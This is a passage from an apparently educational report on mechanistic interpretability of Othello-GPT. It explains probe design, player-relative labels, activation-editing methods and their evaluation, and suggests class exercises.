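The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task, but it could also memorise most of the nonsense labels. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reduce this memorisation, but cutting the hidden layer to ten units did, with almost no loss of accuracy. In lecture slides that cover this work, Mueller gives the intuition that a powerful probe may simply store the information in its own parameters.

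*Understanding AI from the Inside*, an overview from November 2026, still presents selectivity as the check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the network. But copying the method directly to Othello would probably fail because there are only 60 moves. A linear probe with 512 inputs can easily memorise a random label for each, so linear and nonlinear probes alike might score close to 100% on the control task. A student could make the task harder by giving random labels to pairs of consecutive moves, of which there are up to 3,540.

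*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that selectivity penalises probes for being good at learning, and that more complex probes reduce the risk of misjudging what a network has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probe read a randomised network instead of a trained one, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe.

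The Othello results partly support both linear and nonlinear probing. Anyone who had trusted only linear probes would have wrongly concluded from their 20% error that Othello-GPT barely tracked colour. The nonlinear probe correctly found the information, but people then wrongly inferred from its low error that the network stored that information nonlinearly.

The randomised network helps rule out the possibility that the probe computes the board itself instead of reading it from the model. Its activations also carry traces of the moves, so a probe that could replay games from such traces should do well on it too. The probe's hidden layer lowered the error by at most 2.5 points on the randomised network, compared with as much as 20.5 points on the synthetic model. The probe probably could not have produced that difference alone.

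The randomised baseline only partly guards against the possibility that the probe computes the board itself. An untrained network may scramble the order of the moves so badly that no probe of this size could recover it, while a trained network may preserve the order in a form the probe can use. A trained network could also compute something short of the full board, so that the probe does the last step, and the baseline rules out neither possibility. It also applies only to the size of probe and amount of data used, so a student who doubles the probe's hidden layer has to run it again.

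### Mistakes in fitting and scoring

Average accuracy over the whole board can be misleading, because the four centre squares are never empty and most of the others are empty early in the game. Nanda found the classes quite unbalanced on some squares, but ordinary linear probes still worked. The imbalance is a greater risk in scoring a probe than in training it. A student should report accuracy on occupied squares separately, as Garg does for some simple baselines, and plot it by square and by move number. For yes-or-no labels where one answer is rare, such as whether the last move flipped a disc, Nanda and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines the share of real flips that the probe finds with the share of its reported flips that are real.

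Consecutive boards in a game are nearly identical. For example, the boards after the fifth and sixth moves of the opening differ only on c5, d5 and e5. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the probe can score well on the second by remembering the first. The random split used by Li and colleagues allows this, but it probably did little harm with so much data. Nanda and colleagues tested on 1,000 held-out games and report up to 98.7% accuracy for the nonlinear colour probe.

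A small class project is at much greater risk. Fifty games supply 2,950 positions, while a nonlinear probe with 64 hidden units has 32,960 weights for each square. The remedy is to assign whole games to training or testing before flattening the arrays. Garg did this with 60% of games for fitting, 20% for choosing the layer and the type of classifier, and 20% for a single final test. The second group is needed because picking the best of eight layers on the test games would inflate the final score. Even with this split, the earliest positions will appear in both the training and test games, since every game starts with one of four moves.

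Nanda found that the residual stream vector at the first move was about 20 times as long as at any other move. A linear probe's scores grow with the length of the activation, so when a probe is trained on all moves together, the few first-move examples can have an outsized effect. Nanda left out the first five and last five positions of each game, which also made the task somewhat easier than the original one.

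Pooling Black's and White's turns hurts a linear probe more when the labels are colours. This is why a linear probe worked once Nanda looked at every other turn.

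## Why the board looked nonlinear and turned out to be linear

Between October 2022 and March 2023, the published evidence pointed to a nonlinear representation of the board. Li and colleagues could not read the disc colours with a linear probe, but after they edited the network's activations, it usually predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The later layers could evidently use information that a linear probe could not read.

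The board's apparent nonlinearity seemed to conflict with the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks store each feature they compute as a direction in activation space. The hypothesis is plausible because networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and a matrix can easily pick out any set of directions. If it holds for Othello-GPT, a linear probe should find every feature the network has finished computing, and moving an activation along a feature's direction should change that feature. Nanda writes that a truly nonlinear board would have contradicted many of his beliefs about how networks work and made him more pessimistic about reverse-engineering them.

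Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, predicted in advance that the nonlinear probe was doing some computation of its own on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation itself was nonlinear. Nanda heard about their discussion only later, and cites it as evidence that the answer was not obvious beforehand.

### A weekend of work and one neuron

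Nanda first thought of taking apart one of the released nonlinear probes, but that looked tedious, so he explored the network instead. He played Othello against a computer for up to an hour to get a feel for the game. He then excluded games with passes and measured how much each layer contributed to the scores of legal moves. He learned little from plots of the attention heads at the time, but they showed that some heads attended only to every other move, which he later recognised as the first hint.

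Nanda made progress with activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. He took the first 30 moves of a game and made a second version with a different last move, which changed the square C0 from legal to illegal. (He numbers columns from zero, so C0 is on the left edge.) He then copied activations from the first run into the second, one piece at a time, to see which would restore the high score for C0. Patching a single neuron out of about 16,000 restored 75% of the difference. It was neuron 1393 in layer 5, counting layers from zero.

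To find out what this neuron responds to, Nanda ran 50 games through the network and picked the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, where the neuron was most active. He averaged those boards in three ways. The first average recorded only whether each square was occupied, the second counted black discs as +1 and white discs as −1, and the third also reversed those signs on every other move. The third average showed a clear pattern on D1 and E2, the next two squares along the diagonal from C0.

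With Black to move, the neuron responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2. With White to move, it responded to the opposite colours. In both cases, the player to move can place a disc on C0 and trap the opponent's disc on D1 between it and their own disc on E2. The neuron was therefore detecting one way for C0 to be a legal move, regardless of whose turn it was.

A few other neurons also made sense only on the sign-reversed board. Nanda wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". He would normally have checked more neurons before acting on this idea, but he had decided to work fast and was late for work, so he went straight to training probes. Relabelling the boards seemed fiddly, so he kept the colour labels and fitted one linear probe to the positions where Black moves next and another to those where White does.

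Both probes were almost perfect. Each also worked fairly well on the other player's turns when Nanda swapped black and white in its answers, although it did worse on the corners. The two probes had learned directions that were nearly negatives of each other.

Nanda's account of the weekend is good teaching material because it includes the dead ends. He credits the result to studying one narrow question in depth and then testing a big idea early. He also says he was probably lucky, and that beginners may get into trouble if they copy his speed.

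### Accuracy with the new labels

Nanda and colleagues later ran a fuller comparison. They replaced the two separate probes with one linear probe per layer and marked each square as mine, yours or empty. These are the accuracies they report, in per cent, with layers numbered from zero:

| Layer | Linear, colour | Nonlinear, colour | Linear, player-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
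| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With player-relative labels, the best linear probe gets about one square wrong in every four boards, compared with about 16 squares on each board for a linear probe with colour labels. The player-relative linear probe is also more accurate than the nonlinear colour probe, although a nonlinear probe with 64 hidden units per square has more than 20 times as many weights.

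The columns of this table probably start at different points in the network. In the original paper, the nonlinear colour probe is 88.7% accurate after the first layer, which matches the table's layer 1. The linear colour probe's 62.2% at layer 0 is hardly better than the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues get by always naming the most common state of each square at each move. So the two colour columns seem to start before the first layer, and the player-relative column after it. Shifting a column by one row doesn't change which probe is more accurate, but a student who expects 62% after the first layer and gets 75% hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

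Hazineh and colleagues found almost the same thing in a network they trained themselves, so the result doesn't depend on one set of released weights. Their linear colour probes were between 74.9% and 75.8% accurate at every layer. With player-relative labels, accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth. The two teams' player-relative figures differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.

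In an earlier report on the same project, Chiu and colleagues explain why they had expected a linear code. The network computes its move scores from the last activation in a single linear step, so a board that it uses for those scores should be linear too. They chose these labels because legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player to move. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. A network that stored discs as black or white would need to combine those colours with whose turn it is before it could use them.

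### Colour as a product

The failure of the linear colour probe comes down to a small piece of algebra. For an occupied square, let $m$ be +1 if the disc is mine, meaning that it belongs to the player who moves next, and −1 if it is yours. Let $p$ be +1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. If +1 stands for black and −1 for white, the colour of the disc is

$$c = m \times p$$

| Disc | Next to move | $m$ | $p$ | Colour $c$ |
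|---|---|---|---|---|
| mine | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| yours | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| mine | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| yours | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the network stores $m$ and $p$ as two directions. A linear probe can then only compute a score of the form $am + bp + d$, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The two black rows require $a + b + d > 0$ and $-a - b + d > 0$. Adding these gives $2d > 0$. The two white rows require $-a + b + d < 0$ and $a - b + d < 0$. Adding these gives $2d < 0$, so no choice of $a$, $b$ and $d$ satisfies all four conditions.

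A hidden layer with two ReLU units is enough to solve the problem:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(m + p) + \text{ReLU}(-m - p) - 1$$

If $m$ and $p$ have the same sign, one unit gives 2 and the other gives 0, so the result is +1. If their signs differ, both units give 0 and the result is −1. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes learned something like this. A student could check this by comparing the input weights of a trained probe's hidden units with the mine/yours direction and with a direction for $p$. To find the direction for $p$, Nanda suggests taking the vectors that the network adds to mark each position in the move list, and subtracting the average for odd positions from the average for even ones.

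The algebra also explains why two separate probes work. When Black moves next, $p$ is always +1, so $c = m$. When White moves next, $c = -m$. Each case is linear, but the two directions are opposite, so they cancel when one probe has to fit both.

If they cancelled completely, the probe could detect which squares are occupied but would identify their colours only by chance, giving an error of 26.6%. The observed errors are all a little lower, ranging from 20.4% in the original experiments on the synthetic model to 25.6% in the later comparison by Nanda and colleagues, leaving out layer 0.

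The proof only rules out a perfect linear probe, so these figures don't contradict it. A linear rule can get three of the four rows right, for example by predicting "black" only when $m$ and $p$ are both +1. If the rows were equally common, this rule would get only about 13% of squares wrong. Training doesn't produce this rule because cross-entropy loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, and when the four rows are equally common, a linear probe minimises the loss by giving black and white equal probabilities.

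The rows are not equally common in real games. Every move adds a disc of the mover's colour and flips at least one more, so the player who has just moved tends to own more of the board. In the six-move opening from the start of this report, White has seven of the ten discs after c5. Over all six boards, the last player to move owns 29 of 45 discs, or 64%. A probe can exploit this without using $m$ by reading whose turn it is and giving every disc the other player's colour, which is a linear rule. This probably explains at least part of the gap between 26.6% and the observed errors.

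Garg's baselines show the same effect without any neural network activations. They use a simple description of the game that ignores flips and records, for each square, whether anyone has played there, how many moves ago, and whether the player now to move or the opponent made that move. From this description, Garg's best classifier gets 80% of squares right with colour labels, and a linear one gets 76%. With player-relative labels, the figures are 81% and 80%. The linear classifier loses more on colours because the description gives players relative to the turn, and converting that to colour means multiplying it by a variable for whose turn it is, which a linear classifier can't do.

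### Setting the reversal as an exercise

A class can rediscover this result if the instructor withholds the player-relative labels. Students first fit a linear colour probe to activations from the middle of the network, and should get about 75% accuracy. They then fit a nonlinear probe, see a much higher score, and write down what they think the difference means before going on. Most will probably write that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

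The next step is to split the linear probe's errors by move parity, meaning whether the position comes after an odd or an even number of moves. The overall error rate will probably be similar in both halves, so a student would also need to separate the errors by the disc's true colour to see a difference. If the probe has learned to favour the colour that just moved, it should misclassify white discs as black after Black's moves, and black discs as white after White's.

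Students then fit a colour probe to the odd positions only. Its accuracy should rise to around 99% on held-out odd positions. On even positions it should fall to about 47%, because the probe still classifies the empty squares correctly but gets almost every disc wrong. These errors are the best clue in the exercise, because a probe that had learned nothing about colour would get half the discs right. A probe that gets nearly all of them wrong must have learned the colour information and reversed it.

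The last step is to relabel the boards. If the board program stores black as +1, white as −1 and empty as 0, students can multiply each board by +1 or −1 according to whose turn it is and fit one probe to all positions. Chiu and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to Nanda's pair of probes. It is also simpler, and Nanda says that in hindsight he would do it this way.

A good control is to reverse the signs in a different pattern, for example on two moves out of every four. The new label is still a product of $m$ and something that varies during the game, so accuracy should stay near 75%. If it rises to 99% as well, the code probably has a mistake.

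The choice of layer matters less than students may fear. Nanda trained his probes on layer 6 because it seemed late enough to be safe, and later found that the network finishes computing the board by layer 4. The same probe worked well on layer 4 without retraining, but less well on layers 3 and 7.

### Whose discs are "mine"

"Mine" could refer to the player who moves next or the player who just moved. Published work on Othello-GPT generally means the player who moves next, but it's easy to get this wrong in code. Nanda and colleagues label black discs "mine" at odd timesteps and white discs "mine" at even ones. This is correct when timesteps are counted from zero, because entry 0 holds the activation after Black's first move and entry 1 holds the activation after White's reply, when Black moves next. A student who applies the same rule but counts from one will label the wrong discs "mine",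 namely those of the player who just moved.

The student can't detect the mistake from the probe's accuracy, because swapping the two names throughout leaves the task unchanged. The mistake causes trouble when the student uses the probe for something else, such as an edit that is meant to turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the mover's but does the reverse. Nanda had a similar problem in his analysis of neuron 1393, where +1 ended up meaning "theirs" because he hadn't yet realised he would need a convention. He was thinking in terms of the next and previous player, and Olah suggested the simpler "my" and "their".

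An easy check is that the disc just placed belongs to the player who placed it, so under the usual convention it should be labelled "yours" in every position, unless the next player has to pass.

Passes cause a more serious problem. Counting moves to work out whose turn it is fails after a pass, as it does for colour labels, so every later disc gets the wrong player-relative label until another pass corrects it. The equivalence between one relabelled probe and Nanda's pair of probes also assumes that the players strictly alternate.

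Nanda avoided the problem by dropping games with passes or fewer than 60 moves. A better solution is to have the board program track whose turn it actually is and use that for the labels. If a move leaves the opponent with no legal move, the same player moves again, so the disc just placed is "mine", which is the one exception to the check above.

A pass breaks the link between whose turn it is and whether the number of moves played is odd or even. Garg measured a high share of legal predictions right after a pass, which suggests that the network usually tracks the player to move, since the other player has no legal moves at that point. Students could test the internal board in the same way by training a probe on games without passes, running it on positions after a pass, and checking whether its output matches the true turn or the move count.

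### Is "linear" too easy to claim?

Nanda changed the labels until a linear probe worked, and a sceptic might say that this is always possible. In the extreme case, a researcher could pick a random direction in activation space and label each position by the sign of its activation's projection onto that direction. A linear probe would predict this meaningless label almost perfectly.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of the problem, with an analogy from Wattenberg. Suppose a network computes gravitational force, which depends on the squared distance between two objects, and one of its neurons holds that value. Someone probing for distance would call the representation nonlinear, while someone probing for squared distance would call it linear. Whether a representation is linear depends on the labels as well as the activations.

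Seen this way, the original measurements still hold. Nobody has found a linear probe that accurately separates black from white on both players' turns. The mistake was to conclude from this that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda and colleagues say their results add to the earlier paper rather than contradict it.

The player-relative labels are also not arbitrary. A program computes them from the rules of the game, without using activations. The relabeling is the same for all 64 squares and all games, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can reverse it. Nanda got the idea for the labels from neuron 1393, before training any probes. Other parts of the network fit them too, including attention heads that follow one player's moves. Adding the probe's directions to an activation edits the model's internal board.

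Garg's baselines are a more direct test of whether the new labels are simply easier to predict. If they were, the baseline that ignores flips should also have improved, but its accuracy rose only from 80% to 81%. The accuracy of the linear probe on the network rose from 74.5% to 98.6%. The probe had been less accurate than this baseline with the old labels, but with the new ones it closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

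So the objection is right in principle but matters little here. It would matter more if someone tried 50 sets of labels on a language model and reported the one that reached 80%, because that score might be due in large part to trying so many. Students should therefore report every labelling they tried, with a simple baseline for each.

It is less clear how to find the right labels when a network's task has no obvious second variable like the turn. Chiu and colleagues think guessing the right representation is crucial to this kind of work. One way to inform the guess is to split the data by a variable that might matter, fit a separate probe to each group and compare the probes' directions. If they are opposite, the right label is probably the product of the original label and that variable. This only works if somebody thinks of the variable. Nanda counts the Othello result as moderate evidence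 that networks generally store features linearly, which seems fair for one small network trained on one game. It is stronger evidence that we can learn little about how a network stores something from a failed linear probe alone.

### What the 64 squares have in common

The successful linear probe has a separate direction for each state of each square, 192 in all. Nothing in the probe connects the direction for "mine on C4" with the one for "mine on C5". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) examines whether these directions are built from shared parts.

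Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state: mine, yours or empty. It also learns a linear map $M$ that turns an activation $x$ into a small matrix $B$, which records which state goes with which square. The score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s, c) = r_s^{\top} B f_c, \qquad B = M(x)$$

The probe uses the same vector for "mine" on every square and the same vector for C4 whatever is on it. For a fixed square and state, the score is still a linear function of the activation. The probe therefore yields 192 ordinary directions, one for each square and state, but they all come from 64 square vectors, three state vectors and one map.

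With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe, and both reach about 99% accuracy. The state vectors need at least two dimensions, one to separate empty squares from occupied ones and another to separate mine from yours. If the square vectors have 64 numbers each, the probe can treat every square separately and is just the linear probe in another form, so only the compressed versions are informative.

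A standard compression method might work just as well on a table of 192 directions. To test this, Lee and colleagues compressed the trained linear probe using truncated singular value decomposition, which keeps only the most important dimensions. With about as many parameters as the new probe, the compressed probe's accuracy fell to 85%. It needed roughly 50% more parameters than the new probe to get back to 99%.

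This comparison somewhat favors the new probe. Lee and colleagues trained it in its compressed form but compressed the linear probe only after training. The new probe also uses up to 104 dimensions of the activation (52 × 2), while the compressed linear probe of similar size uses only 80. A linear probe trained from the start with 104 dimensions would be a fairer comparison.

The arrangement of the square vectors is more convincing. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the squares with the nearest vectors. About 60% of these were adjacent to it on the board, and most of the others were in the same row, column or diagonal. For Othello-GPT, the number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were.

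They repeated the measurement on artificial activations, made by adding up a random vector for the state of each square on real boards. Distance explained 24% of the variation, although these activations had no built-in geometry. Neighbouring squares tend to have related contents in real games, and the probe reflects this. The figure was 3% with randomly coloured boards. Some of the map-like structure therefore comes from the games, but Othello-GPT's activations add a good deal more.

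Lee and colleagues show that the network's directions can be factored into square vectors and state vectors. They don't claim that the network multiplies these vectors together, or that it keeps squares and players in separate parts of its activations. They suggest that linear directions in other networks may also be projections of richer structures. The method has the same weakness as relabelling, since a researcher has to know which structure to look for before training the probe.

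## Editing the board inside the model

A linear probe can read about 99% of the squares from Othello-GPT's activations, but Nanda points out that this information could be a leftover or a side effect of some other computation. Editing the activations tests whether the network uses the board to choose moves.

Othello suits this test because flipping one disc often changes the legal moves. After the six-move opening, Black can play b6, c4, c6, g4, g5 or g6. If the disc on e3 were white instead of black, Black could no longer play b6 or g5 but could play e2. If an edit to e3 changed only the probe's output, the network would still predict b6 and g5.

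### Gradient edits

Li and colleagues start each test with an unfinished game, a square to change and its new content. They run the network on the game and pause it after a chosen layer. They then change the activation at the last move by gradient descent, as in the Heidelberg session, until the nonlinear probe's output matches the altered board. They run the next layer on the edited activation, edit its output in the same way, and continue up to the eighth layer.

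Researchers repeat the edit at later layers because those layers can undo it. The edit changes only the last position in the move list, so the residual streams at earlier positions still carry information about the original game, and attention heads keep copying it forward. In one example, the researchers flipped a disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the probe's output returned to the original colour after the sixth. When they repeated the edit at the later layers, the network stopped reversing it.

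Starting after the fourth layer gave the best results, which means five edits. An earlier start disturbs layers that haven't yet formed a reliable board, while a very late start leaves too few layers to compute the new moves. The paper is slightly inconsistent here, since an appendix calls the fifth layer the best start and gives a higher error for it, so it is worth having students try both.

One activation encodes all 64 squares, so an edit to one square could change others. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this with a penalty:

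$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{s} + \beta \sum_{r \neq s} \mathcal{L}_{r}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{s}$ is the probe's loss on the square being changed, $\mathcal{L}_{r}$ is its loss on each of the other squares, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty didn't clearly help, since the average error was 0.22 without it and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it.

Nanda was wary of the method because gradient descent can push an activation far from anything the network normally computes. He still considered the result very strong evidence because the later layers produced the legal moves for the edited board, which is a nontrivial computation.

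### Linear edits

With player-relative labels, an edit needs no gradient descent. For his first attempt, Nanda took the probe's directions for one square and combined them into a unit vector $v$ that points from "yours" to "mine". The number $x \cdot v$ is the activation's coordinate along that direction. He reversed this coordinate after layer 4, counting from zero, and left the rest of the activation alone:

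$$x' = x - (1 + k)(x \cdot v)\,v$$

With $k = 1$ the coordinate changes sign and keeps its size, and with $k = 0$ it disappears. The first edit worked with $k = 1$, but others needed tuning, and Nanda tried values up to 16. One edit worked well only when he moved it to layer 3, and changing two discs at once had a weaker effect. Newly legal moves tended to score lower than ordinary legal ones. For example, an edit that raises a move's log probability from −11 to −4 gives it a probability of only about 1.8%, compared with about 14% for an ordinary legal move. Nanda called these edits the weakest part of his investigation because they were a handful of case studies.

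One likely problem is that this method scales whatever coordinate is already there. If the coordinate happens to be close to zero, reversing it changes almost nothing. Nanda suspected that a change of fixed size would work better, and Nanda and colleagues later used one:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{s,c}$$

Here $w_{s,c}$ is the probe's direction for state $c$ on square $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They add this vector at every layer. In the example above, Black moves next, so turning e3 white means adding the "yours" direction for e3. Adding the "empty" direction erases the disc.

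The formula in their paper can mislead a student because it appears to add the probe's output instead of its direction. The directions can also differ in length, so the same $\alpha$ may edit one square more strongly than another. Lee and colleagues avoid this by dividing each direction by its length first.

### Counting the errors

Li and colleagues score an edit by counting the $N$ legal moves on the edited board and taking the network's $N$ most probable moves. The error is the number of illegal moves in that list (false positives) plus the number of legal moves missing from it (false negatives).

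With e3 turned white, the legal moves are c4, c6, e2, g4 and g6, so $N = 5$. Suppose the network's top five predictions after the edit are c4, c6, g4, g5 and g6. They wrongly include g5 and leave out e2, so the error is 2.

The baseline, called the null intervention, scores the unedited predictions against the edited board. Before the edit, the six original legal moves have nearly equal probabilities, so which one falls outside the top five is almost arbitrary. If it is b6 or g5, the error is 2, and otherwise it is 4. The baseline can therefore exceed the number of squares whose legality changes, which averaged 2.12 in the benchmark of Li and colleagues.

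They built two sets of 1,000 cases, one with boards that legal play can reach and one with boards that it can't. Nanda and colleagues used the same setup with 1,000 cases and added erasures. The average errors were:

| Edit | Edited | Null intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, colour flip, reachable boards | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Gradient, colour flip, unreachable boards | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Linear, colour flip | 0.10 | 2.72 |
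| Gradient, erased disc | 0.11 | 2.73 |
| Linear, erased disc | 0.02 | 2.73 |
| Linear, positions after move 30 | 0.11 | 1.99 |

These results are even better than they look. The network's list of moves is as long as the list of legal moves, so each illegal move it includes leaves out a legal one, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors per case over 1,000 cases therefore means that at most 60 cases contained any error, and for linear erasures at most ten did. The success of erasing is striking because the network's input still contains the move that put the disc there.

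The score is limited because it depends only on how the moves rank. A newly legal move with a probability of 1.8% counts as a full success if every illegal move is less likely. Li and colleagues also measured how far the predicted probabilities were from an equal split among the legal moves, and found a similar trend. A student can add up the probabilities of the illegal moves as a second check.

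Lee and colleagues check that every target board has a different set of legal moves from the original. If turning over a disc left the legal moves unchanged, an edit that did nothing would score nearly perfectly, and the average would be a poor measure of how well the edit works.

### Latent saliency maps

Edits can also show which squares matter for a particular prediction. Li and colleagues take the network's top move, edit the squares of the board one at a time, and record how far the move's probability falls each time. If $p_0$ is the probability before any edit and $p_s$ is the probability after an edit to square $s$, the square's saliency is

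$$S_s = p_0 - p_s$$

They colour the board by these values and call the result a latent saliency map, because it comes from the network's internal board rather than its input.

In the synthetic model, the squares with high values were exactly those that made the move legal. The maps for the championship model also highlighted many other squares. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since good players consider more than legality. This is plausible, but the edits may be partly responsible. Nonlinear probes were much less accurate on the championship model, so edits based on them may well have more side effects.

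In the six-move opening, Black can play b6 because it traps the white discs on c5 and d4 against the black disc on e3. Changing the color of c5 or e3 would make the move illegal, so both squares should stand out on the map. But b6 would stay legal if d4 were black, because it would still trap c5 against d4. The d4 square should therefore not stand out, even though the move flips its disc. Li and colleagues noticed this pattern and explained it the same way.

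Black's c4 is a harder case because either of two lines makes it legal: it traps d4 against e4, and d5 against e6. Changing any single disc on those lines would leave c4 legal, so the map would be almost blank even though the move depends on them. A student can reveal the dependence by editing one disc on each line at the same time.

A small value can also be an artefact. Turning e3 white reduces the number of legal moves from six to five, so the probability of c4 should rise from about 17% to 20%, even though c4's legality doesn't depend on e3. Hazineh and colleagues map the change in a move's score before the softmax, which should reduce this problem. Their maps also cover moves that are currently illegal and show which edits would make them legal.

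### Replacing the whole board, and edits that fail

*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin's report from a student fellowship at the University of Chicago, describes larger and stranger edits. Baldwin trained a network of the same shape on five million random games, and it predicted legal moves in 99.8% of positions. Adding probe directions at just one layer flipped two discs at once on the network's internal board, and its predictions were nearly perfect after a little tuning.

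Another edit turned A1 from white to black. This should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the network gave a low probability to B4, which was legal. The probe showed that the edit had also turned B2 black. Adding $\alpha w_{A1}$ to an activation changes the probe's score for B2 by $\alpha\, w_{B2} \cdot w_{A1}$. This change is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular, but directions for neighbouring squares tend to be similar.

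Baldwin could not tell whether the network's own directions overlap or whether the probe had learned that the contents of A1 and B2 are correlated in real games. The network's predictions after the edit fitted a board with a black disc on B2, so in either case the edit changed something the network uses.

To avoid such spillover, Baldwin replaced the whole board. Baldwin chose the 192 scores that the linear probe should give for the desired board and calculated an activation that would produce them:

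$$x' = W^{+} b$$

Here $b$ is the list of desired scores and $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the probe's matrix $W$. Because an activation has 512 numbers, many activations give the same scores, and the pseudoinverse gives the shortest of them. Choosing $b$ took some guesswork. Baldwin set the scores by looking at averages from real positions.

The new activation overwrites the old one completely, including anything the probe doesn't read. The network still mostly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. In roughly 28,000 tests that paired positions from different games, replacement worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6.

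Baldwin also trained a probe that read whose turn it was with over 99% accuracy. Adding the probe's "black to play" direction after the first layer made the network rebuild its board for the other player over the next few layers. The rebuilt board had mistakes, and in one example two illegal moves received as much probability as the legal ones. These edits worked poorly in the first few moves of a game and had to be stronger at later layers.

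The most instructive failure came when Baldwin trained a new network on generated games in which each type of player favoured one corner, playing the available move closest to it 80% of the time. A probe on this network identified the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 93% on the original network, which had never trained on biased games, so most of the accuracy came from information that any network tracking the board would have. The remaining gap suggested that the new network might also represent the preference itself.

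Edits gave little support to that idea. Baldwin could sometimes change the network's top move, but the original top move still ranked above the other legal moves. No setting fully reversed the preference from top left to bottom right, and stronger edits made all moves, legal or illegal, about equally likely. The edit immediately scrambled the internal board, and later layers repaired it. A player who favours a corner has many discs there, and the probe had probably learned, at least in part, to detect those discs. Editing along such a direction changes the discs on the internal board as well as any preference.

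### When a readable board is also editable

In a player-type probe, high accuracy and weak control may simply reflect a poor choice of feature. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found the same mismatch for the board itself by changing the rules of Othello. They trained networks with the same architecture on four versions of the game:

- the standard game
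- a version in which players may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and trapped discs still flip
- the same placement rule without flipping
- the standard placement rule without flipping

They then turned over one disc after 20 moves and compared three kinds of edit. The linear edit makes the smallest change to an activation that gives the linear probe the desired output, and its strength is adjustable. The gradient edit follows Li and colleagues. The inverse-map edit uses a separate small network, trained to predict the activation from the board, and replaces the original activation at one layer with the network's output. Baldwin's whole-board replacement is similar but inverts an existing probe.

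Their main score is the Edit Index:

$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{old} - d_{new}}{d_{old} + d_{new}}$$

Here $d_{old}$ is the distance from the edited prediction to the correct prediction for the original board, and $d_{new}$ is the distance to the correct prediction for the edited board. Both count only squares whose legality changes. The index runs from −1 for no change to +1 for a perfect edit. At +0.8, the edited prediction is nine times closer to the correct prediction for the edited board than to the one for the original board. An edit counts as a success if it reaches at least +0.4 and reduces the error over all moves by at least a quarter.

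| Rules | Linear probe skill | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flipping | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Probe skill is the fraction by which the probe reduces the errors made by always guessing each square's most common state. The board is readable in all four networks, but only the standard one responds well to every edit.

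The last row is the clearest example of an accurate probe that doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Without flipping, the standard placement rule makes every game fill the same checkerboard, so a square's colour never varies. A probe only has to detect that the square is full, and it scores perfectly even on an untrained network. The network doesn't have to represent colour separately from the square, so an edit has nothing to change.

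The third row needs more caution. Under those rules, legal moves depend on colour, and the network predicts them almost perfectly, so it must use information about colour somewhere. But edits based on either probe fail. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted the inverse map only to activations from move 20, the map's Edit Index on the same cases rose to +0.86. That map also worked at nearby even-numbered moves but failed at odd ones, when the other player moves. A failed edit may therefore mean only that the researcher changed the activation in the wrong way.

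Brodjian and colleagues explain the pattern using causal states. A causal state is the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full history does. In standard Othello, a move flips 2.2 discs on average, and they suggest that few summaries simpler than the board would predict legal moves equally well. With adjacent placement and flipping, the average is 0.27, which may allow more shortcuts.

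The researchers tested this idea in a different setting, Rayworld, where a network receives two moving discs as a row of brightness values and predicts the next row. Probes could read the discs' positions, but edits based on those probes failed. The network seemed to redraw the next image gradually without using the positions. The researchers then made the network fix its internal state before it received the viewpoint of the next image, so that this state had to work for every possible view. In a version with eight brightness values, the Edit Index of the linear edit rose from +0.21 to +0.55.

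This supports the view that a state becomes editable when good prediction requires the network to summarise the past in that form. The evidence for Othello is less direct, because changing the rules also changes the games and the difficulty of the task. The main results come from one network per set of rules, although two more training runs for each set gave similar results for the successful edits.

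Even a successful edit usually lasts for only one prediction, because the network reads the whole history again at the next step, and that history still describes the original world. In Rayworld, an inverse-map edit scored +0.61 on the next image but −0.63 one step later. A student who edits Othello-GPT's internal board, appends the predicted move and runs the network again without the edit should likewise expect the old board to return.

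### Choosing the strength and the layers

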